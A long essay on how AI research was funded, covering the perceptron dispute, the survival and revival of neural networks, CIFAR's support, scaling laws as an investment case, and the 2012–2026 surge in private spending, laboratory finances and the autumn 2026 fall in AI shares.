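Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in 14 years. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model left out the most important part, which is how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the power of their computers. If adding researchers never brought diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of researchers.

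This makes 1980s spending look less wasteful. Buying fifty workstations instead of one fast computer let fifty people try their own ideas, rather than letting a few people try larger ones. Because researchers didn't know which methods would work, the workstations may have been the better purchase.

### Was computing power the limit?

The formula gives how many years sooner the hardware would have arrived. AI itself would have arrived sooner only if researchers also had the methods and data to use that hardware. Hanson noted that Moravec's examples came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those areas needed too much computing power. They instead chose problems that they believed depended on how much knowledge their programs contained.

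Speech recognition is the strongest example for Moravec's argument. James and Janet Baker had a statistical method by 1975, but in 1984 an IBM system still needed a mainframe running overnight to process one sentence. More computing power in the 1970s would probably have helped a lot, but a rough calculation suggests that it was not enough on its own. If "overnight" means eight hours, a usable program needs ten seconds per sentence, and a home computer costs a thousandth as much as a mainframe, then getting from the 1984 system to the home dictation program of 1997 took an improvement of almost three million times in speed per dollar. Moravec's doubling times account for a factor of about 2,000, so better methods must have supplied much of the rest.

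Data mattered as well. Sphinx II, a speech program that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of extra signal-processing hardware. Its developers trained it on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers, whom they rewarded with pizza and ice cream. A sponsor could have paid for such recordings in 1975, but computers then had little room for them. The older PDP-10 had about 1.2 million bytes of memory, and a single picture of a million points, at one byte per point, would nearly fill it.

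Some symbolic AI also needed fast computers. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP resolved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

Expert systems are the clearest case where computing power was not the main obstacle. Their owners struggled to keep thousands of rules up to date, and faster computers would not have solved that problem. Wlodzislaw Duch, another of the commentators on Moravec's paper, noted that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences a second its machines would perform, and that "not much came out of it". Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power. In *ripples and puddles* he allowed that the belief that hardware was already sufficient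 "can seem plausible for reasoning", but called it preposterous for sensing.

Hardware also affected which methods worked best. Moravec observed that at 1 MIPS the best vision programs were carefully written by hand, while at around 100 MIPS programs that learned from examples did better. Character readers made the same shift between the late 1980s and the 1990s. A researcher who fairly compared the two approaches on a 1-MIPS computer would have chosen hand-written rules, and might have wrongly concluded that learning was a poor approach at any speed.

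A budget 100 times larger in 1975 might therefore have moved speech and vision research ahead by a good part of the 13 years the formula gives, if researchers had spent some of the money on recordings and pictures and had been willing to try methods that learn. It would have helped expert systems much less.

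## How neural network research survived on little money

In 1975 few AI researchers would have spent extra money on methods that learn from examples. The best known of these methods, the neural network, had lost most of its American funding in the 1960s, during a dispute over Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. A few researchers carried on, mostly outside AI departments, and their approach led to the takeoff after 2012. Sponsors therefore influenced which ideas people pursued as well as how much work they did. The contribution of the few sponsors who stayed to the later success is harder to judge.

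### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights after errors. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert studied what a network with a single layer of adjustable weights could learn.

One simple task such a network can't learn is to say whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose an input counts as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, the two weights are a and b, and the threshold is t. The perceptron has to meet four conditions:

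| Inputs that are on | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 ≤ t |
| Only the first | Yes | a > t |
| Only the second | Yes | b > t |
| Both | No | a + b ≤ t |

The second and third conditions make a + b greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, a + b is also greater than t, which contradicts the fourth condition. More training can't help, because no suitable weights exist.

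One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. If this unit switches on only when both inputs are on, the output can add the two inputs, subtract twice the value of the extra unit, and switch on when the total is above 0.5. The total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

Papert (1988) writes in *One AI or Many?* that a small one-layer perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but it takes a very large network to learn whether a picture shows one connected object or several.

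Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with more layers. They gave only their "intuitive judgement" that adding layers would be "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Papert later complained that AI researchers had treated their book as proof against all neural networks, although more than half of it described things perceptrons could do.

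Papert also admitted to some hostility. Part of the motive, he wrote, was that funding and research energy were being wasted on practical uses of neural networks. Minsky had been blunter in 1981, when he told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those". Papert was writing after neural networks had become popular again, when he had more reason to play down the attack.

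### Who lost the money and who gained it

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) came too late to have caused the collapse of neural network research. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) and found that two of the three main American groups had left the field before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. The group at SRI stopped in 1966, when the money for its neural network machine ran out.

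Rosenblatt continued his research at Cornell University but couldn't pay for the large machines he wanted. His main sponsor was the Office of Naval Research, which gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Denicoff was certain that, well before the book appeared, Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more money because he was not offering a large practical payoff. Rosenblatt had few other sponsors to ask, since ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974, according to a report that Olazaran cites.

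A Cornell colleague, however, said at a memorial in 1971 that Rosenblatt had recently had hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and that the Mansfield Amendment had made it melt "like summer snow". He may have been counting grants for Rosenblatt's other work, which included memory experiments on rats. Either way, Rosenblatt was short of money for perceptrons by the end of the 1960s.

Symbolic AI gained the most. The centres at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had ARPA's money and computers, and the SRI group joined them by moving into robotics and building Shakey. ARPA therefore paid some of the same people to do a different kind of AI. The Navy office was less partisan, since it had also supported Minsky's early work at MIT, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM.

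Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the accepted story, in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks had no future, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its system for allocating resources. At the time, the evidence was open to other interpretations. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed out in a 1970 review that perceptron researchers regarded the one-layer version as "a temporary handhold", but by then few sponsors supported them.

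This argument is convincing about the book but less so about the whole dispute. Olazaran's method assumes that a scientific controversy can't end because one side is technically superior, so he was unlikely to find that the technical problems were decisive. His interviews suggest that they mattered. Nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Navy office, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the components of the time. Declining to buy Rosenblatt a bigger machine was reasonable, but leaving almost nobody in America to look for a training method is harder to defend, because that work needed little equipment.

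### The revival of the 1980s

Research continued in Europe and Japan, and on a smaller scale in the United States. Much of it moved into neuroscience and psychology, where the aim was to explain memory or vision rather than to build intelligent machines. These researchers often didn't know of each other's work. James Anderson, an American who studied memory, recalled that they "were really doing the same thing". In 1979 he and Geoffrey Hinton, a British researcher trained in psychology and AI, organised a small meeting in California to bring them together.

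The group that grew out of the meeting helped solve the training problem. In 1986, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a method called backpropagation, which others had also worked out independently. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for many examples.

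Interest then grew much faster than funding. About 60 people attended a meeting on neural networks in 1985, and 160 came to its successor in 1986, when the organisers ran out of space. In June 1987 a larger conference in San Diego drew 1,500. DARPA did not begin studying whether to fund the field until that October. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, for work due to start in 1989. That is about $14 million a year, compared with the almost $49 million a year proposed.

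The newcomers mostly came from outside AI. Olazaran cites a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, in which 34% had started in electrical engineering, 19% in the physical sciences and 18% in computer science. Few of them knew the earlier work. When a speaker at the 1986 meeting mentioned Widrow's work from 1963, Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody had recognised him.

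### Work under other names

Neural network funding is hard to trace because the names used for the research changed. As symbolic methods took over AI, textbook writers stopped treating neural networks as part of the subject. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences in 1983 and that Patrick Winston's widely used textbook left them out. People who worked on neural networks, often in engineering schools, called their field pattern recognition or machine learning, and some had never thought of themselves as AI researchers.

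The second change followed the collapse of expert systems, when people began to avoid the label "AI". Companies that still automated decisions with rules began calling this "business logic". Neural network researchers had little reason to return to a name that others were dropping. They had their own annual conference from 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI conference. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

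Budgets labelled "AI" therefore understate what neural networks received, especially from companies. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, worked on reading handwritten digits from the mid-1980s and designed neural network chips. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built the technology into commercial machines for reading cheques. The NSF's *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* attributes a 1980s breakthrough in recognising handwritten numbers to researchers the agency funded, while Haigh credits Bell Laboratories. Both may be right, but sponsors' accounts of their own successes need some caution.

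Neural networks remained a minority interest for years after the cheque-reading systems. The standard AI textbook of the mid-1990s had one chapter on them out of 27. By then the leading groups were spread across several institutions and countries. In the following years they included the groups of Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Yann LeCun in New York and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano.

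### The Canadian programme

The best-known patient sponsor was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports long-term research across several disciplines. It started a programme on AI and robotics in 1983. Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, and CIFAR quotes him as saying he came "partly because" it offered him a fellowship. The fellowship let him pursue his research alongside his teaching. Another reason, according to Haigh, was Hinton's opposition to American computer scientists' work on Reagan's missile defence programme.

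In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, according to CIFAR (2024). The institute renewed it in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, and now calls it *Learning in Machines & Brains*. CIFAR had therefore committed to the programme twice before 2012, when an image-recognition contest brought neural networks wide attention.

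The programme's budget was apparently small, at roughly C$1 million a year according to *AI in Canada*, an online history, though this figure is unconfirmed. If it is right, the programme cost about C$8 million between 2004 and 2012. By comparison, the NSF's main division for AI had $169 million in 2011 alone.

A million dollars a year could not have supported several laboratories. Universities paid the professors, and CIFAR gave them time for research and kept distant groups in regular contact. The 1979 meeting suggests that such contact, which costs little, can be valuable when a field is small and scattered.

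In 2019 Hinton made a stronger claim than "partly", saying that without CIFAR he "would never have moved here". Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) printed the remark in an article about Ontario's decision to cancel the rest of a grant to CIFAR worth $4 million a year, when a supporter would naturally stress CIFAR's importance. Even if the stronger claim is true, it explains only why Hinton worked in Canada, since he had already been studying neural networks in Britain and the United States for about ten years.

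### Chips and data that others paid for

Neural networks need far more computation and data than their few sponsors could have bought. The chips that supplied the computation were developed for video games, which have to do much the same arithmetic for every point on the screen, many times a second. Manufacturers therefore designed graphics chips to do many simple calculations at once, and players paid for this development by buying the chips.

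The same design suits neural networks. If each of 1,000 units in one layer connects to 1,000 units in the next, the computer has to do a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor with one arithmetic unit does them one after another, while a chip with 500 small processors can do them 500 at a time, in 2,000 rounds. The program that Hinton and two students entered in the 2012 contest ran on graphics chips, which Haigh describes as a cheap source of parallel computing power.

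Data also came as a by-product of other activities. In the 1970s IBM's speech researchers needed large amounts of English text, which was hard to find in electronic form. Their best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed to defend itself against antitrust charges. Bell Laboratories trained its digit readers on examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate ZIP code reading. Researchers no longer needed such luck once millions of people were putting text and pictures on the internet for their own reasons.

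Fei-Fei Li and her team released ImageNet in 2009, a public collection that, according to NSF, contained more than three million images in 5,000 categories. People had to sort and label the pictures. NSF supported Li through an award for early-career faculty. Public datasets are hard to fund for the reasons Nelson and Arrow gave, since anyone can use them. They also contain no new method, which makes them look less like research. But ImageNet gave researchers a common test on which they could show that neural networks were better than competing methods.

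### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the phrase "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of the same name. She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than other ideas.

The perceptron dispute fits her argument well. Early neural network machines stored their weights as continuously varying (analogue) quantities, but by about 1965 digital computers had become standard. These executed one instruction at a time, which suited symbolic programs. Many people thought simulating a network on such a machine was a poor use of expensive computer time. Olazaran adds that symbolic AI researchers at ARPA-funded centres monopolised access to computers in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Money and hardware therefore reinforced each other, because ARPA bought computers for groups whose methods already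 suited digital machines.

IBM took up speech recognition in the 1970s partly because it wanted a new market for its large computers. The enormous amount of computer time that a statistical method used was therefore less of a drawback for IBM than for a university.

But suitable hardware wasn't enough by itself. Rosenblatt's Mark I was built around his method, and Bell Laboratories designed chips for neural networks in the 1980s, but neither made neural networks dominant. Graphics chips not only suited neural networks but were also cheap, because gamers had created a mass market for them. The hardware lottery is also hard to test, since in hindsight almost any successful method can be said to have suited the machines it ran on.

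### Patient money that didn't pay off

The example of neural networks is not enough to show that sponsors should support unpopular ideas for decades. Denicoff had heard many researchers say that they would have succeeded with "just one more million dollars". Most people who say this never get the money, and some who do still fail.

Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer everyday knowledge, had plenty of time and money. If it really had 400 researchers, it would have needed only five years to reach the 2,000 person-years of work that Lenat thought necessary. It has continued for about four decades and now has 30 million rules. According to Haigh, Lenat's vision failed partly because it proved impossible to build a single consistent body of knowledge, although Cyc still has paying customers.

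The Semantic Web had broader support. Its promoters wanted to describe web pages in a formal language so that programs could reason about them and carry out tasks for users. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe a research boom between 2000 and 2010 that then faded. They reviewed 16 illustrated histories of AI and found that none mentioned it. Some Semantic Web techniques are still in use, and Pitkäranta and Hyvönen think the approach may yet help with AI agents, so it may be too early to judge it. But while CIFAR was supporting neural networks, many more people were probably working on this symbolic approach, which did not lead to the takeoff.

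Artificial life is a closer comparison, because it too was a small field outside mainstream AI. Its researchers studied programs that copy themselves and evolve. In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark listed artificial life, defined broadly enough to include some robotics, as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. It faded as a unified field, although some of the work continued in biology. A sponsor who wanted to back a neglected alternative in the 1990s could reasonably have chosen it.

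### How much did the small grants matter?

One view is that a few patient sponsors saved neural networks, the approach that eventually succeeded. This is most plausible for the years before 1986, when there were few researchers and no generally accepted way to train networks with several layers. More support might have produced a training method sooner. Papert thought that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease". His example is a network that learned the two-input task described above after 2,232 training steps. If each step took 1,000 instructions, a PDP-10 from 1968 would have finished in about 11 seconds.

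Papert meant this as a criticism, since it implied that the new networks had solved only toy problems. But it also means a shortage of computing power can't explain why so few people looked for a training method in the 1970s. The loss of funding and status after the perceptron dispute is a better explanation, and it may have delayed the field by several years.

The other view is that neural network research needed little money to survive and lacked only the chips and data to succeed. The writer Gwern similarly argues that DARPA-style funders generally can't make a technology work before conditions are right. Neural network researchers could see that they had a long wait. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski estimated that matching the brain's processing power would take a computer about 100,000 times as fast as the largest general-purpose one of the time, and that such a computer might be affordable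 by 2015 if costs kept falling at the same rate.

This second view fits the years after 1986 better. By then the method was public, more than a thousand people had joined the field, and groups in several countries were working on it. The loss of any one sponsor, including CIFAR, would probably not have ended the research. More money in the late 1980s did not bring a general breakthrough either. When the chips and data arrived, a small team could catch up quickly. In 2009, Hinton and two graduate students took a few months at Microsoft to match a speech system the company had worked on for over ten years.

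They could do this partly because they had spent years learning how to make such networks work, which new teams would have needed time to learn. CIFAR's money probably brought the results forward by a few years at most, and it made it more likely that they would happen in Toronto and Montreal. That was still a very good return on about a million dollars a year.

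## How private capital followed results and then ran ahead of them, 2012 to 2026

Between 2012 and 2018, the largest private payments for AI research mostly came after a successful demonstration. From 2019 investors also paid for results that laboratories had only forecast, and by 2026 one laboratory had signed computing contracts worth many times its yearly revenue. Revenue was also growing very fast, so there was some evidence to support the spending. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, but by 20 November the largest sponsors had barely changed their budgets.

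### The 2012 contest

The ImageNet contest of 2012 gave entrants 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program got a new picture right if the correct label was among its five guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described their entry in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The entry's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

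Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two graphics cards. The cards sold for about $500 each, so any research group could have afforded them. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of only 18.2%.

The three then formed a company, DNNresearch, and put it up for auction in December 2012. It had no product, and the team's main equipment had cost about $1,000. Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, recounts the sale in *Genius Makers* (2021). Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and a young London company called DeepMind all bid. Hinton stopped the auction when Google's offer reached $44 million, or almost $15 million per person, because he preferred selling to Google over getting a higher price.

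The result clearly came before the money here. But Google had started its own neural network project in 2011, so the contest mainly showed it which people were worth paying for, rather than creating its interest in the field.

### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build a general artificial intelligence. They had no product or results. Legg told Metz that they needed an investor who could afford to lose a few million and was contrarian enough to ignore the professors, who would all advise against investing. Peter Thiel, an early backer of Facebook, became that investor. Hassabis got his attention at a conference by talking about chess instead of the company. According to Metz, Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million.

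Successful founders have a reason to stress how few people believed in them, so the story may be exaggerated. But the small sum supports it, since it was about a twentieth of what Google paid for DNNresearch two years later.

In December 2013 DeepMind published a paper describing a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and beat a human expert at three of them. Google bought the company the next month for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports, though talks had begun before the paper came out.

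Google then paid for years of research that earned little. DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018, according to its British accounts, and its parent company, Alphabet, waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts in 2019. Alphabet has many products, and Nelson expected such companies to pay for basic research.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its backers pledged $1 billion but gave much less. In a 2024 statement about its dispute with Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

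In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing in the following years. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

OpenAI had little to sell at the time. Its language model GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs but was only a research demonstration. Microsoft's reasons for investing became public later, in the US government's antitrust case against Google. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written to colleagues that he was "very, very worried" after comparing Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's own. Microsoft funded OpenAI before it had a product, but did so in response to results that Google had already achieved. Fear of competition from Japan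 had similarly increased AI funding in the 1980s.

| Date | Payment | What the recipient had already shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | About £2 million to DeepMind | Nothing |
| December 2012 | $44 million for DNNresearch | The ImageNet win |
| January 2014 | $400–650 million for DeepMind | A program that played Atari games |
| December 2015 | $1 billion pledged to OpenAI | Nothing, though its researchers were well known |
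| July 2019 | $1 billion to OpenAI | GPT-2, but no product |
| January 2023 | A reported $10 billion to OpenAI | ChatGPT, which millions of people were using |

Private funding therefore came before some results and after others. The funding that came before results was small until 2015, and DeepMind's early funding helped produce the demonstration for which Google later paid hundreds of millions.

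### Scaling laws as an investment case

In the 1980s DARPA could only guess when the breakthroughs in its plans would come. From 2020, language model researchers had a better way to predict what a sponsor's money would buy. That year Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as they added computation, data or connections. A laboratory could fit the curve to cheap models and predict the error of an expensive one before paying for it.

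Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the method in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable connections in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. L, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of money can remove, because people's next words are partly unpredictable.

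DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion connections and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If an investor pays for ten times as much computation, the laboratory can make N and D each about 3.16 times as large, because computation is roughly proportional to N × D. The loss then falls from 1.94 to about 1.86, a drop of slightly less than 4%. Before the increase, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens, and afterward among about 6.5.

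The exact numbers are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got different constants. With their constants, the same tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.07.

The method predicts loss well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But nobody can calculate from the predicted loss whether a model will write reliable software, what customers will pay or whether a competitor will undercut the price. In the sponsor's rule for funding a project, scaling laws raised p, the chance of technical success, but left V, the value of a success, and s, the sponsor's share of it, as uncertain as before.

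Laboratories asked investors to take that second step on trust. Anthropic, an OpenAI rival that several of the scaling-law researchers helped to found in 2021, prepared a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in 2023. It described plans for a model ten times as capable as the best of the day, gave the amount of computation the model would need and estimated the cost at $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic could estimate the computation and the cost, but nothing in the formula corresponds to "ten times as capable".

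The published scaling laws can't have prompted Microsoft's first investment, which came six months before Kaplan and colleagues' paper, although OpenAI may have shown Microsoft early results. The scaling laws better explain why budgets kept growing afterwards. Each larger model was another test of whether performance improved as predicted, and a sponsor who had seen the prediction hold several times had less reason to fear that the next investment would be wasted.

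### What the money bought, and what it earned

Most figures for the cost of training a model are estimates by outsiders. The figures below for 2017 to 2024 come from Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, which values the computation at roughly what it would cost to rent.

| Year | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Two graphics cards for the ImageNet network | About $1,000 |
| 2017 | The first Transformer, the design behind later language models | About $900 |
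| 2020 | GPT-3 | $4.3 million |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | $78 million |
| 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1, largest version | $170 million |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI's researchers estimated about $40 million, counting only the part of the hardware's life that the training used up. The two figures differ by a factor of more than two, which is small compared with the growth from 2017 to 2024.

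Anthropic's listing documents give firmer figures for 2026, though they cover the whole laboratory rather than one model. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but this exceeds Anthropic's total spending on computing, so it probably includes other research costs such as salaries.

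The next table compares the money going into AI with the money it earned, in billions of dollars.

| Year | US private investment in AI companies | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | – | – | About 11 |
| 2023 | 67.2 | 0.04 | – | About 150 |
| 2024 | 109.1 | 0.39 | – | About 250 |
| 2025 | 285.9 | 4.6 | 13.1 | About 410 |
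| 2026 | – | 33.2 to September | 50 a year, at October's rate | 720–740 planned |
| **Status** | Compiled by Stanford HAI | Annual accounts to 2025; company-stated for 2026 | Leaked audited accounts for 2025; one unnamed source for 2026 | Company accounts; company forecasts for 2026 |

Anthropic's annual figures come from its prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the half-year accounts. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* gives the total to September.

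Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says that the writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI's 2026 revenue is much less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites one Reuters source who said that OpenAI had told investors it was earning at a rate of $50 billion a year and expected $70 billion by December. Axios had reported a rate of nearly $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources. Someone may have confused the forecast with the current rate.

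Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are also not quite comparable. When Anthropic sells through a cloud company, it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains this practice, which US accounting rules allow.

The capex figures for the latest quarters come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the companies' own reports. The Financial Times put the 2025 total at $410 billion. The figures include Amazon's warehouses and much other spending unrelated to AI, especially in the early years. They also include buildings and machines that serve customers, so they should not be read as a research budget. Still, the growth since 2023 is mostly due to AI, and it is far steeper than any earlier growth in the four companies' capex.

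### From capability to revenue to more spending

When a better model attracts paying customers, investors expect the next model to make money too, and the laboratory orders more computing power to train it. Anthropic's accounts show this cycle. Its revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025, and its programming tool, Claude Code, drove much of the growth after that. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its first in the six quarters that the prospectus covers.

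The company still reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Almost $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because investors held notes that would turn into shares and the shares had become more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million.

Timing is the weak point, because Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it "must grow" its customer base and revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

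Nobody outside the company knows exactly how large those commitments are, because Anthropic left the total out of the public version of the filing, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in cloud contracts, and Tom's Hardware gets about $800 billion by adding equipment leases, upper limits and estimates. Anthropic can leave a contract with Musk's SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice after early 2027. But it owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to an amended prospectus cited in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

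Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio while spending $103 billion a year, it would need about $214 billion in annual revenue. That is about 3.2 times its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

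How hard that is depends on which growth rate is right. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, and at that pace Anthropic would get there in three more quarters. But the investor Michael Burry calculated that growth had slowed to between 3% and 7% a month in August and September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Flags Complex Circular Financing Webs With Anthropic's Compute Liabilities*. At 5% a month it would take about two years, and at 3% more than three. Even two years might be soon enough, because the capacity arrives gradually, but at the slowest rate Anthropic would be paying for more computers than its revenue could cover at the old margin.

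Burry also calculated that revenue per dollar of computing fell to $1.70 in the third quarter, which implies a computing bill of about $10 billion. Israel National News gives only about $5 billion, which would mean the ratio had risen steeply. That figure may be the increase over the previous quarter.

### Debt, and suppliers who invest in their customers

For years the large technology companies paid for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and retail, but by the third quarter of 2026 most of them no longer could. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. They covered the gap, about 14% of the spending, by drawing on reserves and raising money.

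*Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language article on Finance.ua, reports Financial Times figures that show how uneven the strain is. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for operations and capital expenditure.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | More than 50 | −9.1 |
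| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 |

It was Meta's first negative quarter since it went public in 2012. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over.

Bonds fill part of the gap, and share sales and leases fill some of the rest. Five large companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta planned to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, and that SpaceX agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers. Unlike companies that spend their own profits, companies that borrow to build depend on lenders' opinions.

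Suppliers also invest in the laboratories that buy from them. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on the company's servers. The cloud company can report $10 billion of sales and owns part of the laboratory, although no outside customer has paid anything. If enough sales come from such deals, demand looks stronger than it is. Burry compares this with the telecommunications boom that ended in 2002, when equipment makers financed customers who later couldn't pay.

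OpenAI's 2025 accounts fit this worry fairly well. It had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. It paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, so investors were covering a good part of its costs.

Anthropic's accounts fit the circular pattern less well. Burry traces about $41 billion of its capital to Amazon and Google, both of which sell it computing power. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had used up only $9.4 billion, so customers' payments must have covered most of its bills. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to Anthropic, because $65 billion of the money came from a round that closed only on 28 May, according to Futurum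 Group. Burry also sees a weakness in cloud companies billing and collecting 48% of Anthropic's revenue. Those payments still come from the businesses that use Claude, so they are not circular in the same sense, though the arrangement makes Anthropic more dependent on its suppliers.

### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. The four big spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value between them after reporting their results at the end of the month. Alphabet's shares fell about 13%, although its revenue was growing. Investors seem to have objected to the spending, since the shares of Microsoft, the only one of the four with cash left over, hardly moved.

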